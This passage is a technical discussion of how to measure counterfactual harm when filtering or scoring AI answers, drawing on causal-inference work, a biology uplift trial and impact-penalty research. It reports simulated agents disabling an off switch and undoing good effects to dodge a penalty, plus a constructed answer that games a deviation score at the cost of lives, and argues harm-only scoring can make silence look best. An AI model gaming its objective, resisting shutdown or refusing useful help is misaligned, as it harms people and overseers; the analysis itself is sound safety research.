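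The choice of default level matters as much as the choice of default answer. Beckers and colleagues describe a patient who can take a medicine that keeps them stable, at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery that restores full health but has a small probability p of killing them. If the default level is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of p. If the patient has got used to the medicine and the default is 0.5, the medicine causes no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.5p.

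One of their objections to Richens and colleagues is that a default action can never count as harmful, yet a doctor who follows the guidelines may still harm a patient who has a rare reaction. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a point of comparison and need not be what the guidelines require. Any act is harmless compared with itself, just as a drug trivially has no effect compared with itself. Someone judging a single death can therefore avoid the problem by picking another default, but a guardrail with one fixed default can't, so it will never count D as harmful.

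The two accounts also differ on answers 1 and 2. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default level and compare each treatment with all the alternatives. On their account, answer 1 harms 16% of patients, because treatment 2 would have saved 80% of the 20% who die. Answer 2 harms 20%, which is everyone treatment 2 kills. This includes the 4% of patients who would have died whatever the doctor did, because the treatment killed them before the disease could. The disease is a backup cause in these cases, which need a separate analysis. Without these patients, answer 2 would also harm 16%, and answer 1 would no longer be the less harmful one.

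A stronger objection in *Quantifying Harm* is that if no treatment is the default, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Someone who only wanted to minimize harm would leave patients untreated rather than use treatment 2, even though that treatment raises the survival rate from 50% to 80%. The objection applies less to the harm-penalized utility, which also counts the lives saved. Per 100 patients, silence scores 50 and answer 2 scores 80 − 10λ, so silence scores higher only if λ is above 3. But Richens and colleagues used λ values of 10 and 100 for aripiprazole, and considered a relatively large value appropriate for medicine. With either value, an answerer that knew only of treatment 2 would say nothing, and 50 of every 100 patients would die instead of 20.

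Richens and colleagues reply with objections to the rival definition. In one example, Eve plans to rob Bob but wouldn't dare if he were holding a golf club. Alice, who knows nothing about this, keeps her golf clubs instead of giving them to Bob, and Eve robs him. The rival definition counts the robbery as harm only if the default level is higher than Bob's position after it. But under that definition Alice then harmed him too, because her gift would have prevented the robbery. If the default action is "no gift", she merely failed to help. They also point out that doctors usually describe a medicine's harm by comparing patients who took it with a control group, and don't call it harmful because another medicine would have suited a particular patient better.

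The judgement also depends on which alternatives are on the list. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* describes a self-driving car that steers into a safety fence to avoid a stationary car, and injures its driver. If the only other option was to do nothing, the driver would have been worse off, and the manufacturer can argue that the car was right to injure him. The driver replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered around the obstacle. If the list includes that option, the manufacturer can no longer use this defence.

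This is a serious difficulty for judging answers, because the alternatives to a text are all the other texts the system could have produced, and for almost any patient who dies, one of them would have led to a cure. If being cured is the default level, nearly every death after an answer counts as a harm done by that answer. Richens and colleagues also object that the definition requires a search through the possible actions, which is impractical when there are many. A default answer requires only one comparison, which is a good reason to prefer it for a filter, even though the designers have to defend their choice of default.

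### Ranking more than two answers

Comparing two answers at a time can lead to a circle. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, construct a hypothetical example with three ways of treating latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease. They rank six outcomes from worst to best:

1. Death within a year.
2. Tuberculosis that resists strong antibiotics.
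3. Tuberculosis that resists weak antibiotics.
4. Latent tuberculosis.
5. A cure with side effects.
6. A cure without side effects.

With no treatment, one-sixth of the patients die and the rest still have latent tuberculosis. Strong antibiotics cure half the patients, with side effects, and leave the other half with the infection that resists strong antibiotics. Weak antibiotics cure one-sixth without side effects and leave five-sixths with the infection that resists weak ones.

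Sawant and Stensrud also describe a population in which healthier patients tend to do better under every treatment. For 600 patients, it looks like this (with a correction to the third group, which as printed does not fit the trial figures):

| Patients | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 200 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| 200 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

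Strong antibiotics are better than no treatment for 400 patients and worse for 200. Weak antibiotics are better than strong ones for 400 and worse for 200. Yet no treatment is better than weak antibiotics for 400 and worse for 200.

The same circle arises in any population consistent with the trial results. Those results imply that strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between one-half and two-thirds of patients, and that weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for a share in the same range. No treatment does better than weak antibiotics for between two-thirds and five-sixths. A doctor who switches to any treatment that helps at least as many people as it harms can therefore go from no treatment to strong antibiotics, then to weak ones, and then back to no treatment.

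A program that drafts several answers could do the same. If it keeps the best draft so far as its default, and replaces it whenever a new draft helps more people than it harms, its final answer depends on the order in which the drafts appear. A fixed default prevents this, because each draft then gets a single number. But the choice of default decides the ranking. Counting the patients harmed in the table above:

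| Default | Harmed by no treatment | Harmed by strong antibiotics | Harmed by weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 200 | 400 |
| Strong antibiotics | 400 | 0 | 200 |
| Weak antibiotics | 200 | 400 | 0 |

Each treatment ranks as the least harmful when it is the default. A program that selects the least harmful answer will always return its default, or an answer that ties with it, so harm alone is useful for vetoing answers but not for choosing among them.

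Sawant and Stensrud say the circle arises because their measure counts people and ignores how much each person gains or loses, so avoiding death counts the same as avoiding side effects. They consider giving every harm a greater weight than every benefit, but the measure would still treat large and small harms alike. In the table, the circle remains until a harm weighs more than twice as much as a benefit, and after that the program never switches.

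The formula of Richens and colleagues does measure the size of each loss, and their Theorem 1 implies that the harm-penalized utility can't lead to such a circle. A program that used it would replace its default only if the new answer raised expected utility by more than λ times the expected harm. Harm is never negative, so every replacement would raise expected utility, and the program could never return to an answer it had left. It could still get stuck, though. If each outcome's utility is its number in the list, all three treatments have an expected utility of 3.5, so with any λ above zero the program keeps whichever one it started with.

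People's judgements of harm can also seem to form a circle. In a case by Alastair Norcross that Beckers and colleagues discuss, one early death seems worse than 5 million moderate headaches. Exposing 5 million people to a poisonous gas, with a one-in-a-million risk of death for each, seems worse than one death. But the headaches seem worse than the same risk from driving to buy headache pills. Beckers and colleagues explain that people exaggerate the unfamiliar risk from the gas and ignore the familiar risk from driving, so they are judging two different things. This may explain the judgements, but it is a poor reason to copy people's weights into a score for answers, since the expected number of deaths is five in both cases.

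Sawant and Stensrud's alternative is to drop the case-by-case comparison. On their *interventionist* definition, a treatment is harmful if its expected utility is lower than that of the standard treatment. This always gives a consistent ranking, and the designers can estimate it from ordinary trials, because they need to know only how often each outcome follows each treatment. They do have to decide how good each outcome is, and that decision can produce any ranking of the three treatments:

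| Utilities of outcomes 1 to 6 | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 0, 3, 4, 5, 9, 10 | 4.2 | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| 0, 1, 5, 8, 9, 10 | 6.7 | 5.0 | 5.8 |

With the utilities in the second row, strong antibiotics are best and no treatment is worst. The utilities in the third row reverse that order, although both sets rank the outcomes the same way. Readers can at least see why the two rows disagree, because the third row gives infections that resist strong antibiotics a utility almost as low as that of death.

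If the only outcomes are survival and death, and harms and benefits have equal weight, counting people and comparing expected utilities lead to the same choice, and no circle can arise. This applies to the death counts in the outbreak and to answers 1 and 2, which tie at 80% under the expected-utility rule even though answer 2 kills people who would have lived. To prefer answer 1 for that reason, a designer has to estimate how many of the patients who die after each answer would have survived without it.

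## Estimating what would have happened without the answer

No patient both receives a treatment and goes without it, so nobody can count these deaths directly. Kallus (2022) calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference in *What's the Harm?*. Likewise, once a hospital has read an AI's answer, nobody can observe what it would have done without one. Answering every question therefore provides evidence about p₁, the probability of harm with the AI's answers, but none about p₀, the probability without them.

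### What a randomized trial measures

Researchers usually estimate what would have happened without the answer by randomly choosing who receives it and comparing the outcomes of the two groups. Random assignment matters because people who choose to consult an AI may be sicker or better informed than those who don't.

In the outbreak, the researchers would have to randomize hospitals rather than patients, because each hospital reads the answer once and treats all its patients accordingly. Splitting the patients within a hospital would also violate Kallus's assumption that one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome, because if half the patients recover quickly, the nurses have more time for the rest. With enough hospitals, the trial would show that 22% of patients die without answer A and 6.4% die with it. These two rates are enough to calculate excess harm and the log-odds score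 of Bengio and colleagues.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) used this design to measure how much AI answers add to what beginners can do. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on the same five biology tasks. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet plus language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The main endpoint was finishing a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with the models finished it (5.2%), compared with five without them (6.6%).

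A difference of one person is weak evidence. The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues also pooled the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned. They estimate that access to the AI models multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

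The data are therefore compatible with the AI lowering success by a quarter, making no difference, or raising it 2.6-fold. Under the model, the probability of some increase is 85.5%. The data are good evidence against a tenfold uplift on such tasks, but they don't show the uplift is zero.

This estimate is too uncertain to settle whether a guardrail should withhold the answers. If the harm event were success at a rare and dangerous task, a 1.42-fold increase would score about 0.35 in log-odds, and a guardrail with a threshold of ln 2 (0.69) would release the answers. At the upper end of the interval, the score would be about 0.96, and the guardrail would withhold them.

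The group without the models could still use search engines, watch videos and read forums, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. The trial therefore estimates what AI adds for people who already have the internet, which is the relevant figure if askers could look elsewhere anyway, but not what it adds for people with no other help. It also measures the effect of eight weeks of access, with an average of 23 prompts a day, so it is weak evidence of the effect of any single answer. The models tested were from mid-2025, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

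The choice of endpoint also matters. Counting only finished sequences would miss that people with the models tended to get further through the intermediate steps of the tasks. For each task, the analysis gives a probability of 81% to 96% that access helped with this.

People's own estimates of what difference the AI made may be unreliable, though they would cost less to collect than trial data. Between the second and eighth weeks of the trial, people without the models became more convinced that AI would have helped them, while people with the models became less convinced that it had.

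### The same trial results can hide different amounts of harm

Suppose a very large trial of answer A confirms the outbreak figures exactly. Let h be the number of the 1,000 patients who would survive with silence but die with A. Everyone then falls into one of four cells:

| | Survive with A | Die with A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survive with silence | 780 − h | h | 780 |
| Die with silence | 156 + h | 64 − h | 220 |
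| Total | 936 | 64 | 1,000 |

The trial determines the totals but not h. As *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains, a trial doesn't show the same person's outcome both with and without treatment. No cell can be negative, so h lies between 0 and 64. If h is 0, answer A saves 156 people and kills nobody. If h is 64, it saves 220 people and kills 64 others who would have lived without it. Excess harm is −156 in both cases.

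The same reasoning works for any harm event that either happens or doesn't. Let q₀ be the share of people who do well without the answer, and q₁ the share who do well with it. Then

max(0, q₀ − q₁) ≤ share harmed ≤ min(q₀, 1 − q₁)

If fewer people do well with the answer than without it, the answer must have harmed at least enough people to account for the difference, which gives the lower bound. An answer can harm only people who would have done well without it, and only people who do badly with it, so the upper bound is the size of the smaller group. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* (2025) credits these bounds to Gadbury and colleagues, who derived them in 2004.

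In an example from Kallus, half the users shown a website's old design click a button, and so do half of those shown the new one. The new design may affect nobody, or it may cause everyone who would not have clicked to click and everyone who would have clicked not to. Testing more users can't show which is true. Kallus proves that the data determine the share of users harmed only if, in every group the researchers can tell apart, the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options.

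In the example by Richens and colleagues, answers 1 and 2 both lead to a survival rate of 80%. Both therefore have the same bounds of 0 to 20 people harmed per 100, even though answer 1 harms nobody and answer 2 harms 10.

Sometimes the lower bound is above zero. In the tuberculosis example of Sawant and Stensrud, strong antibiotics leave half of patients with a resistant infection, but only one-sixth of all patients would have died untreated. At least one-third of patients would therefore have been better off without treatment.

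All of this assumes that each patient's outcome under each option is fixed. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) finds that when outcomes depend partly on chance, a treatment can have a positive probability of harming people even if it improves their chance of recovery. Suppose every patient in the outbreak has a 78% chance of surviving with silence and a 93.6% chance with A, and the two outcomes are independent. About 5% of patients (0.78 × 0.064) would then die with A but live with silence, so counterfactual harm would be 50 deaths per 1,000 even though A improved everyone's chances. If instead the same luck determined both outcomes, so that everyone who would survive with silence would also survive with A, the harm would be zero, and no experiment can show which description is right.

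### Narrowing the range with more information

Researchers can often narrow the range by recording more about each person. They apply the bounds separately within each group of similar people and then average the results. For answers 1 and 2, the relevant traits are resistance to treatment 1, allergy to treatment 2, and being robust enough to survive the disease untreated:

| Traits the researchers can test for | Harmed by answer 1, per 100 | Harmed by answer 2, per 100 |
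|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 20 | 0 to 20 |
| Resistance and allergy | 0 to 20 | 10 |
| Resistance, allergy and robustness | 0 | 10 |

A test for allergy lets us calculate the harm of answer 2 exactly. Half of the 20 allergic patients would survive untreated, but all of them die with the treatment, while everyone else survives with it. A test for resistance doesn't let us calculate the harm of answer 1. Half of the 40 resistant patients survive if treated and half survive if untreated, but these may not be the same patients, so the treatment could kill 20 of them and save the other 20.

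In the middle row, a program that picks the answer with the smaller upper bound chooses answer 2, rejecting the harmless answer 1 only because less is known about it. *Same Predictions, Different Harms* (2026) cautions that an upper bound is the worst probability compatible with the data, not evidence that this much harm occurs. An upper bound can support a cautious veto, but it is a poor way to rank answers when the designers know more about some than others.

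More information can also prove that harm occurred. Kallus used data from a French experiment in which unemployed people received either standard benefits or counselling from a public or private provider. The outcome was whether they had a job within six months. Switching from private to public counselling would slightly raise employment on average, and without data on people's characteristics, the lower bound on the share of people harmed is zero. When Kallus included those characteristics, the lower bound rose above zero, which means that some people who would have found work with private counselling would stay unemployed with public counselling.

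Some kinds of people can do worse after the switch even when the average improves. *Estimation of Treatment Harm Rate via Partitioning* shows that researchers can get the best lower bound on the harm rate by dividing people into just two groups, one containing everyone whose kind does worse on average after the switch and the other containing the rest. The bound doesn't identify which individuals are harmed.

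A filter could use this finding to withhold an answer from the groups that do worse with it. That would remove the harm that can be proven from the data, so the lower bound would fall to zero. But harm within the remaining groups could continue undetected, because populations with the same average effects can differ sharply in how many people benefit and how many are harmed (*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy*, 2026).

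### Assuming how the two outcomes are linked

A designer could ask the AI predictor for a single number instead of a range, but trial data can't confirm that number, even if the predictor's p₀ and p₁ are both exactly right. Similarly, Bellot and colleagues find that someone who sees only an AI system's decisions and their results can put bounds on the harm that the system's internal model predicts, but usually can't determine it exactly.

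The alternative is to state an assumption openly. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the *harm rate* as the probability that a person does worse with the chosen action than with a reference action. Their learning program subtracts a multiple of this rate from the outcome it tries to maximize. In one example with four patients and two points in time, surgery at both points gives the highest total outcome, 30, with a harm rate of one-half. Surgery at the first point and medication at the second lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to one-quarter.

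To calculate the rate, Li and colleagues assume a *copula*, a function that combines two separate distributions into a joint one. If both outcomes follow bell curves and the copula has the matching (Gaussian) form, the formula is

harm rate = Φ( (r₀ − r₁) / √(s₀² + s₁² − 2ρs₀s₁) )

Here r₀ and r₁ are the average outcomes under the reference action and the chosen action, with standard deviations s₀ and s₁, and Φ gives the area under the standard bell curve to the left of a value. The number ρ is the correlation between a person's outcomes under the two actions. A trial can estimate everything in the formula except ρ.

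Suppose an answer raises the average outcome by one point and both standard deviations are one point. The harm rate then depends entirely on ρ:

| Assumed correlation ρ | Harm rate |
|---|---|
| −1 | 31% |
| 0 | 24% |
| 0.5 | 16% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

Even this range depends on the Gaussian copula. If the two outcomes can be linked in any way, Kallus's general bounds for outcomes on a scale allow anything from 0% to 62%.

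Li and colleagues recommend trying several values of ρ, and they tried 0, 0.5 and 1 on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients. With ρ at 0, a penalty weight of 5 lowered the estimated harm rate from 0.268 to 0.081 and the average outcome from 6.06 to 5.11. The harm rate also fell at the other two values. But they report the same rate of 0.268 for the program without a penalty at all three values, even though the rate depends on ρ in their formula. Their results therefore reveal little about how much the measured harm depends on the assumed value of ρ.

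### When an AI narrows the choices

Some assumptions are easier to defend because they concern a particular kind of help. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez, 2024) studies an AI that gives a person a shortlist of possible answers, called a prediction set, and requires them to choose from it. The shortlist can raise accuracy by removing wrong options, but it does harm when someone who would have been right alone is wrong with the system.

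Richens and colleagues would start with a person who used the system and ask how they would have done alone. Straitouri and colleagues do the reverse, asking how a person who worked alone would have done with the system. Averaged over everyone, both definitions count the same cases, but the second lets designers estimate the harm before they release the system.

To do so, they need an assumption about what a shorter list does to people. They consider two:

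- *Counterfactual monotonicity*: if a person would pick the right option from a longer list, they would also pick it from a shorter one that still contains it.
- *Interventional monotonicity*: people are on average at least as likely to be right with the shorter list, as long as it contains the right option.

Under counterfactual monotonicity, the system harms people only by leaving out an option they would have correctly chosen. Designers can count these cases using the choices people make when working alone. But no experiment can verify the assumption, because it compares two choices by the same person in the same situation, and only one of them can be observed.

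Researchers can test interventional monotonicity by giving different people lists of different lengths, but this assumption yields only a range. The lower bound is the count from the first assumption. The upper bound adds every case in which the person was wrong alone and the list contains the right option. This is because people with the shorter list make at most as many mistakes on such cases as people working alone, and in the worst case everyone who makes those mistakes would have been right alone.

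The range can be very wide. Suppose people working alone classify 771 of 1,000 images correctly, and the list omits the right option for 30 images, 15 of which they would have classified correctly. The lower bound is 15 images. The upper bound adds the 214 images that people got wrong alone and for which the list contains the right option, for a total of 229. The harm is therefore between 1.5% and 22.9%. Straitouri and colleagues report that the gap was often large in their data.

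They also provide a way to keep the average harm below a limit that the designers choose. The designers take a sample of n cases in which people worked alone, count the k cases that a given list length would harm, and accept that length if

(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

The extra 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is harmful. With 99 cases and a limit of 1%, the sample must contain no harmful cases. The guarantee covers the average over many cases, and it holds only if counterfactual monotonicity holds and future cases resemble the sample. With interventional monotonicity, the designers must limit the two parts of the upper bound separately.

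Straitouri and colleagues tested the method on photographs blurred with visual noise, which people had to sort into 16 categories. One dataset contains 32,431 choices by 145 people working alone, so the researchers had to simulate how people would choose from a shortlist. A second dataset contains 194,407 choices that 2,751 people made from actual shortlists.

In both datasets, every setting that could shorten the list caused some harm. On the noisiest images, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time. The most accurate settings harmed more than 1% of cases on these images, so keeping harm below 1% meant giving up some accuracy. On clearer images, the two goals hardly conflicted.

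These harm figures assume counterfactual monotonicity, even for the people who used real shortlists. They include only harm from missing options and treat every mistake as equally serious. Monotonicity is a reasonable assumption for a list of animals and vehicles, but much less so for a chatbot's advice. A chatbot rarely removes an option, but its advice can lead a patient to reject the right one while it is still available, and the method would count this as no harm.

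To detect such cases, researchers could ask people to write down their choice before they see the AI's answer, then record whether they change it. However, writing down a choice might make people less willing to change it. If the researchers also know which choice was right, as with the photographs, they can count the harm directly. In the outbreak, they could see the hospital switch treatments, but not which of its patients would have survived on the treatment it gave up.

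## The inaction baseline and the reward for undoing good effects

The comparisons so far have concerned one answer at a time. But a hospital may ask an answerer hundreds of questions, and each answer changes the situation in which the next question comes up. The inaction baseline is the world in which the answerer has been silent since it was deployed, so it suits someone who wants to measure the whole system's effect. If designers combine this baseline with a deviation penalty, however, an answer can score better by cancelling the good it has done.

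### A world in which nobody switched the AI on

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, worked out an early form of this baseline for a hypothetical AI of great power. Their worry was that such an AI could pursue a modest goal by terrible means. An AI with the goal of filtering spam could shut down the internet, and one with the goal of curing a woman's cancer could kill her, which would also destroy the cancer cells. The list of things to forbid grows with the AI's power, so they proposed to penalize the AI for changing the world in any important way:

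U = u − μR

Here u measures how well the AI achieves its goal, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets how much impact matters. In this proposal, u is meant to have an upper limit, so that the AI can't make up for an enormous impact by achieving ever more of its goal.

"Low Impact Artificial Intelligences" measures impact against the world in which nobody ever succeeds in turning the AI on. It defines that world precisely by having the starting signal run through a wire in an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking the signal. Let X be the event that the signal gets through. Chance alone decides whether X happens, much as in a randomized trial, so any predictable difference between the two worlds is due to the AI. People whose AI failed to start would probably try again, so the comparison has to leave those attempts out.

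One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of varied quantities, such as the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. If V is a complete set of values for these quantities, the impact is the largest change in the probability of any such set:

R = max | P(V given X) − P(V given not X) |

An AI could hardly take over the world without disturbing many of these quantities. But the formula treats good and bad changes alike, so saving lives also counts as impact. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that people want a low *negative* impact, and that nobody can define in advance which impacts are negative.

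Another of their measures is how much evidence a very capable observer would need, perhaps fifty years later, to tell whether the AI had been on. Someone who lived in nineteenth-century London and left no trace probably had little impact. Under this definition, an AI can lower its impact by removing the traces of what it did, which would include 156 extra survivors in a hospital.

Any coherent message is a trace too, since it shows that the AI was on. To let the AI say something useful, Armstrong and Levinstein consider exempting its message from the penalty. A separate device sends random messages in the world without the AI, and the penalty compares only worlds with the same message. They warn that the message can still be very dangerous. For an answerer, which has no other output, the exemption would cover nearly every effect that matters.

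The penalty can also exempt one desired result. Suppose an AI gives stock market tips, and after a year its owners announce that the advice was good if their fortune has grown tenfold. The penalty then compares the world in which the AI's tips made them rich with one in which they got rich from lucky random tips. The AI can make a good result more likely, but it has a reason to keep everything else as it would have been.

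Later researchers mostly replaced the baseline in which the AI is absent with one in which it is present but does nothing. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these baselines differ because an AI's presence can itself influence its surroundings. Suppose the hospital dismissed its infection specialists when it bought the answerer. If the answerer stays silent, 220 patients die. If the hospital had never bought it, the specialists would have given the standard advice D, and 142 would have died. Answer E leads to 181 deaths, which is 39 fewer than if the answerer stays silent and 39 more than if the hospital had never bought it.

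The further the two worlds drift apart, the harder it is to say which differences matter. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine an AI that makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who then tips a close election because he had apricots instead of biscuits. They don't want to count this as high impact, so they look for changes that someone could predict in advance. Lindner and colleagues point out that an AI that predicted very accurately would foresee many such chains of events. The AI would then incur a large penalty for almost anything it did, so it would do nothing unless the designers made the penalty too weak to prevent real damage.

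### The rescued vase

Krakovna and colleagues tested the inaction baseline in a small simulated world. A conveyor belt carries a vase towards its end, where the vase will fall off and break. The agent earns 50 points by removing the vase from the belt. It has 20 steps in total, more than the rescue needs, and loses no points for moving. Ideally, it would stay where it is after the rescue. An agent without a side-effect penalty scored 0.98 on a scale where 1 is the best possible performance and 0 means a broken vase.

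With a penalty based on the inaction baseline, many versions of the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and then put the vase back, so it broke. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so an intact vase deviates from the baseline, and the agent receives a penalty at every step until the vase breaks. Krakovna and colleagues call this behaviour offsetting.

A badly chosen penalty weight doesn't explain the result. Krakovna and colleagues tried eight weights between 0.1 and 300, kept the one that performed best in the final 100 episodes, and averaged the results over 20 runs. Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less during the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. By the time the agent chooses whether to put the vase back, it already has its 50 points and nothing else to gain, so even a small penalty weight is probably enough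 to make it return the vase.

The result depended on how the designers measured distance from the baseline. *Unreachability* is how hard it is to get from the actual state to the baseline state. The measures described earlier are *relative reachability*, which is based on the states the agent can reach, and *attainable utility*, which is based on the goals it can pursue. The discounted versions treat a state as less reachable the more steps it takes to get there, while the undiscounted versions measure only whether the agent can get there at all.

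Krakovna and colleagues also ran a test with an off switch, which ends the episode before the agent reaches its goal unless the agent disables it. With the inaction baseline, the two tests came out as follows:

| Distance measure | Leaves the vase off the belt | Leaves the off switch alone |
|---|---|---|
| Unreachability, discounted | No | Yes |
| Unreachability, undiscounted | Yes | Yes |
| Relative reachability, losses only, discounted | No | No |
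| Relative reachability, losses only, undiscounted | Yes | No |
| Relative reachability, all changes, discounted | No | Yes |
| Relative reachability, all changes, undiscounted | No | Yes |
| Attainable utility, losses only, discounted | Sometimes | No |
| Attainable utility, all changes, discounted | No | Yes |

Both measures that penalize all changes led to a broken vase in every version. The undiscounted measures that penalize only losses did not. The agent could always put the vase back on the belt, so taking it off closed off no possibilities and left nothing to offset. With discounting, the extra steps to put the vase back counted as a loss, and offsetting returned. Krakovna and colleagues suspect that attainable utility gave a mixed result because training had not settled.

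But every relative reachability or attainable utility agent that was penalized only for losses disabled the off switch. Staying switched on takes no options away from an agent, so it counts as a gain and isn't penalized. Only undiscounted unreachability passed both tests, and it failed a third. It gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible move, so the agent pushed a box into a corner for good when it could have moved it somewhere less permanent. Krakovna and colleagues report that the off-switch result doesn't hold in another test, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck and the episode continues.

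Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) reported the same behaviour in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*. Their agent, which was penalised for all changes in attainable utility relative to the inaction baseline, passed four of five tests, failing the one with the vase. They explain that it put the vase back to avoid being penalised repeatedly after the rescue.

Penalties on gains are still in use. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on a penalty for absolute change relative to a baseline action, on the grounds that this helps avoid incentives to manipulate or preserve particular capabilities. The off-switch test illustrates that concern, and the vase example shows that the same kind of penalty, with an inaction baseline, can reward an agent for undoing its good effects.

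### An answer that works until autumn

An answer can have the same structure as the rescue of the vase. Suppose the hospital asks about the spring outbreak, and the designers measure an answer's usefulness by the number of spring deaths it prevents. They then subtract a deviation penalty based on the number of patients alive after autumn, weighted by 0.5.

Let F be an answer describing a drug that suppresses the infection for about six months. With F, 40 patients die in spring, the same as with A. The drug then stops working, and another 180 die in autumn. That leaves 780 patients alive, as many as if the answerer had said nothing.

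| | Spring deaths prevented | Alive after autumn | Deviation from silence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 780 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer E | 40 | 819 | 39 | 20.5 |
| Answer D | 80 | 858 | 78 | 41 |
| Answer A | 160 | 936 | 156 | 82 |
| Answer F | 160 | 780 | 0 | 160 |

F scores almost twice as much as A, although 156 more patients die with F. The difference in score is 156 times the penalty weight, so F scores higher at any positive weight, and designers who raise the weight to be careful increase its lead. With a weight above about 1.03, A scores worse than silence, while F still scores 160.

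A program that drafts many answers and returns the one with the highest score will return F if F is among the drafts, even if the program has no desire for patients to die. The credit for preventing the spring deaths is like the reward for rescuing the vase, which the agent keeps whatever happens to the vase afterwards.

Lindner and colleagues trace this kind of failure to what designers leave out of the reward. A task usually matters because of its consequences, but designers can't list and reward them all. The penalty still applies to the unrewarded consequences, which are most of them, because they differ from the baseline. In the outbreak, the designers counted spring deaths because the question was about spring, but preventing those deaths mattered because the patients would go on living. If usefulness meant lives saved by the end of autumn, A would score 156 − 78 = 78 and F would score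 0.

The penalty was supposed to stop the AI from adding effects nobody asked for. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, describe low-impact research as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of what an AI should do. A drug that fails in autumn adds such an effect, yet here the addition removes the penalty. The 780 survivors in the baseline are only what *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) calls a reference point for measuring impact, not a target.

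The result also depends on which numbers the designers compare. With the same usefulness and the same weight of 0.5:

| What the penalty compares with silence | Penalty for A | Penalty for F | Score of A | Score of F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients alive after autumn | 78 | 0 | 82 | 160 |
| Patients alive after spring, plus patients alive after autumn | 158 | 80 | 2 | 80 |
| Deaths in spring, plus deaths in autumn | 82 | 160 | 78 | 0 |

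In the bottom row, F's extra autumn deaths count as a second deviation instead of cancelling the first, so A scores better. In the middle row, the designers count the survivors on two dates, which is closer to what happened with the vase. A is penalized on both dates for the people it saved, and F is penalized only once. If the designers kept counting in later seasons, A would be penalized for as long as those people lived. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives this accumulation as the reason its agents don't use the inaction baseline.

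### Scores that count only harm

Designers could drop the deviation penalty and count excess deaths, which gives these results:

| | Silence | E | D | A | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw excess of total deaths | 0 | −39 | −78 | −156 | 0 |
| Clipped excess of total deaths | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Excess of autumn deaths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 160 |

Raw excess ranks A first. Clipping ties A and F at zero, which removes the incentive to choose F but doesn't penalize it. A veto on total deaths would allow both answers. A usefulness bonus based on spring deaths doesn't break the tie, because both answers prevent 160 of them.

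Counting only autumn deaths shows that F causes 160 more of them than silence does. But it also penalizes answers for keeping people alive until autumn, so A looks worse than D, D worse than E, and E worse than silence. This makes helping less look safer, and a program that picked the answer with the fewest autumn deaths would say nothing.

The autumn death rate is a better guide. Among patients who survive the spring, 2.5% die in autumn with silence, E, D or A, and 18.75% die with F. Even this rate can mislead if the people saved in spring are frailer than the rest. If 10% of the 160 people whom A saves died in autumn, the overall rate with A would rise to 3.75%, and A would look dangerous because it had kept frailer patients alive.

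Case-by-case harm depends on who dies. Suppose that everyone who would survive the spring with silence also survives it with F. Then 960 patients are alive when autumn begins, and 780 of them would have lived through both seasons with silence. If the 180 autumn deaths fall at random, they include about 146 of those 780 patients (18.75%). F then does a great deal of counterfactual harm, although total deaths are the same as with silence.

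But the autumn deaths may not fall at random. The treatment saves 160 people in spring, and another 20 would have died in autumn anyway. If these 180 people are the ones who die in autumn, the same 220 patients die with F as with silence, and the counterfactual harm is zero. This is plausible for a drug that only delays the infection, because the people who die when it wears off are the ones the infection would have killed earlier. A trial that recorded only the number of deaths in each season would give the same numbers whether the autumn deaths fell at random or on these 180 people.

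A can even do worse than F on this measure. Suppose A's 24 autumn deaths occur at random, independently of who would have died in autumn if the answerer had said nothing. About 20 of those 24 people would then have lived had the answerer stayed silent (2.5% of 780 is 19.5). If F only delays deaths, a program that minimizes case-by-case harm will choose F over A.

The harm-penalized utility of Richens and colleagues, which subtracts λ times the harm from the number of survivors, also counts the lives A saves. On the same assumptions, A scores 936 − 19.5λ and F scores 780, so A scores higher only when λ is below 8. When λ is 10, one of the values they used for the antipsychotic drug, A scores 741, which is less than F.

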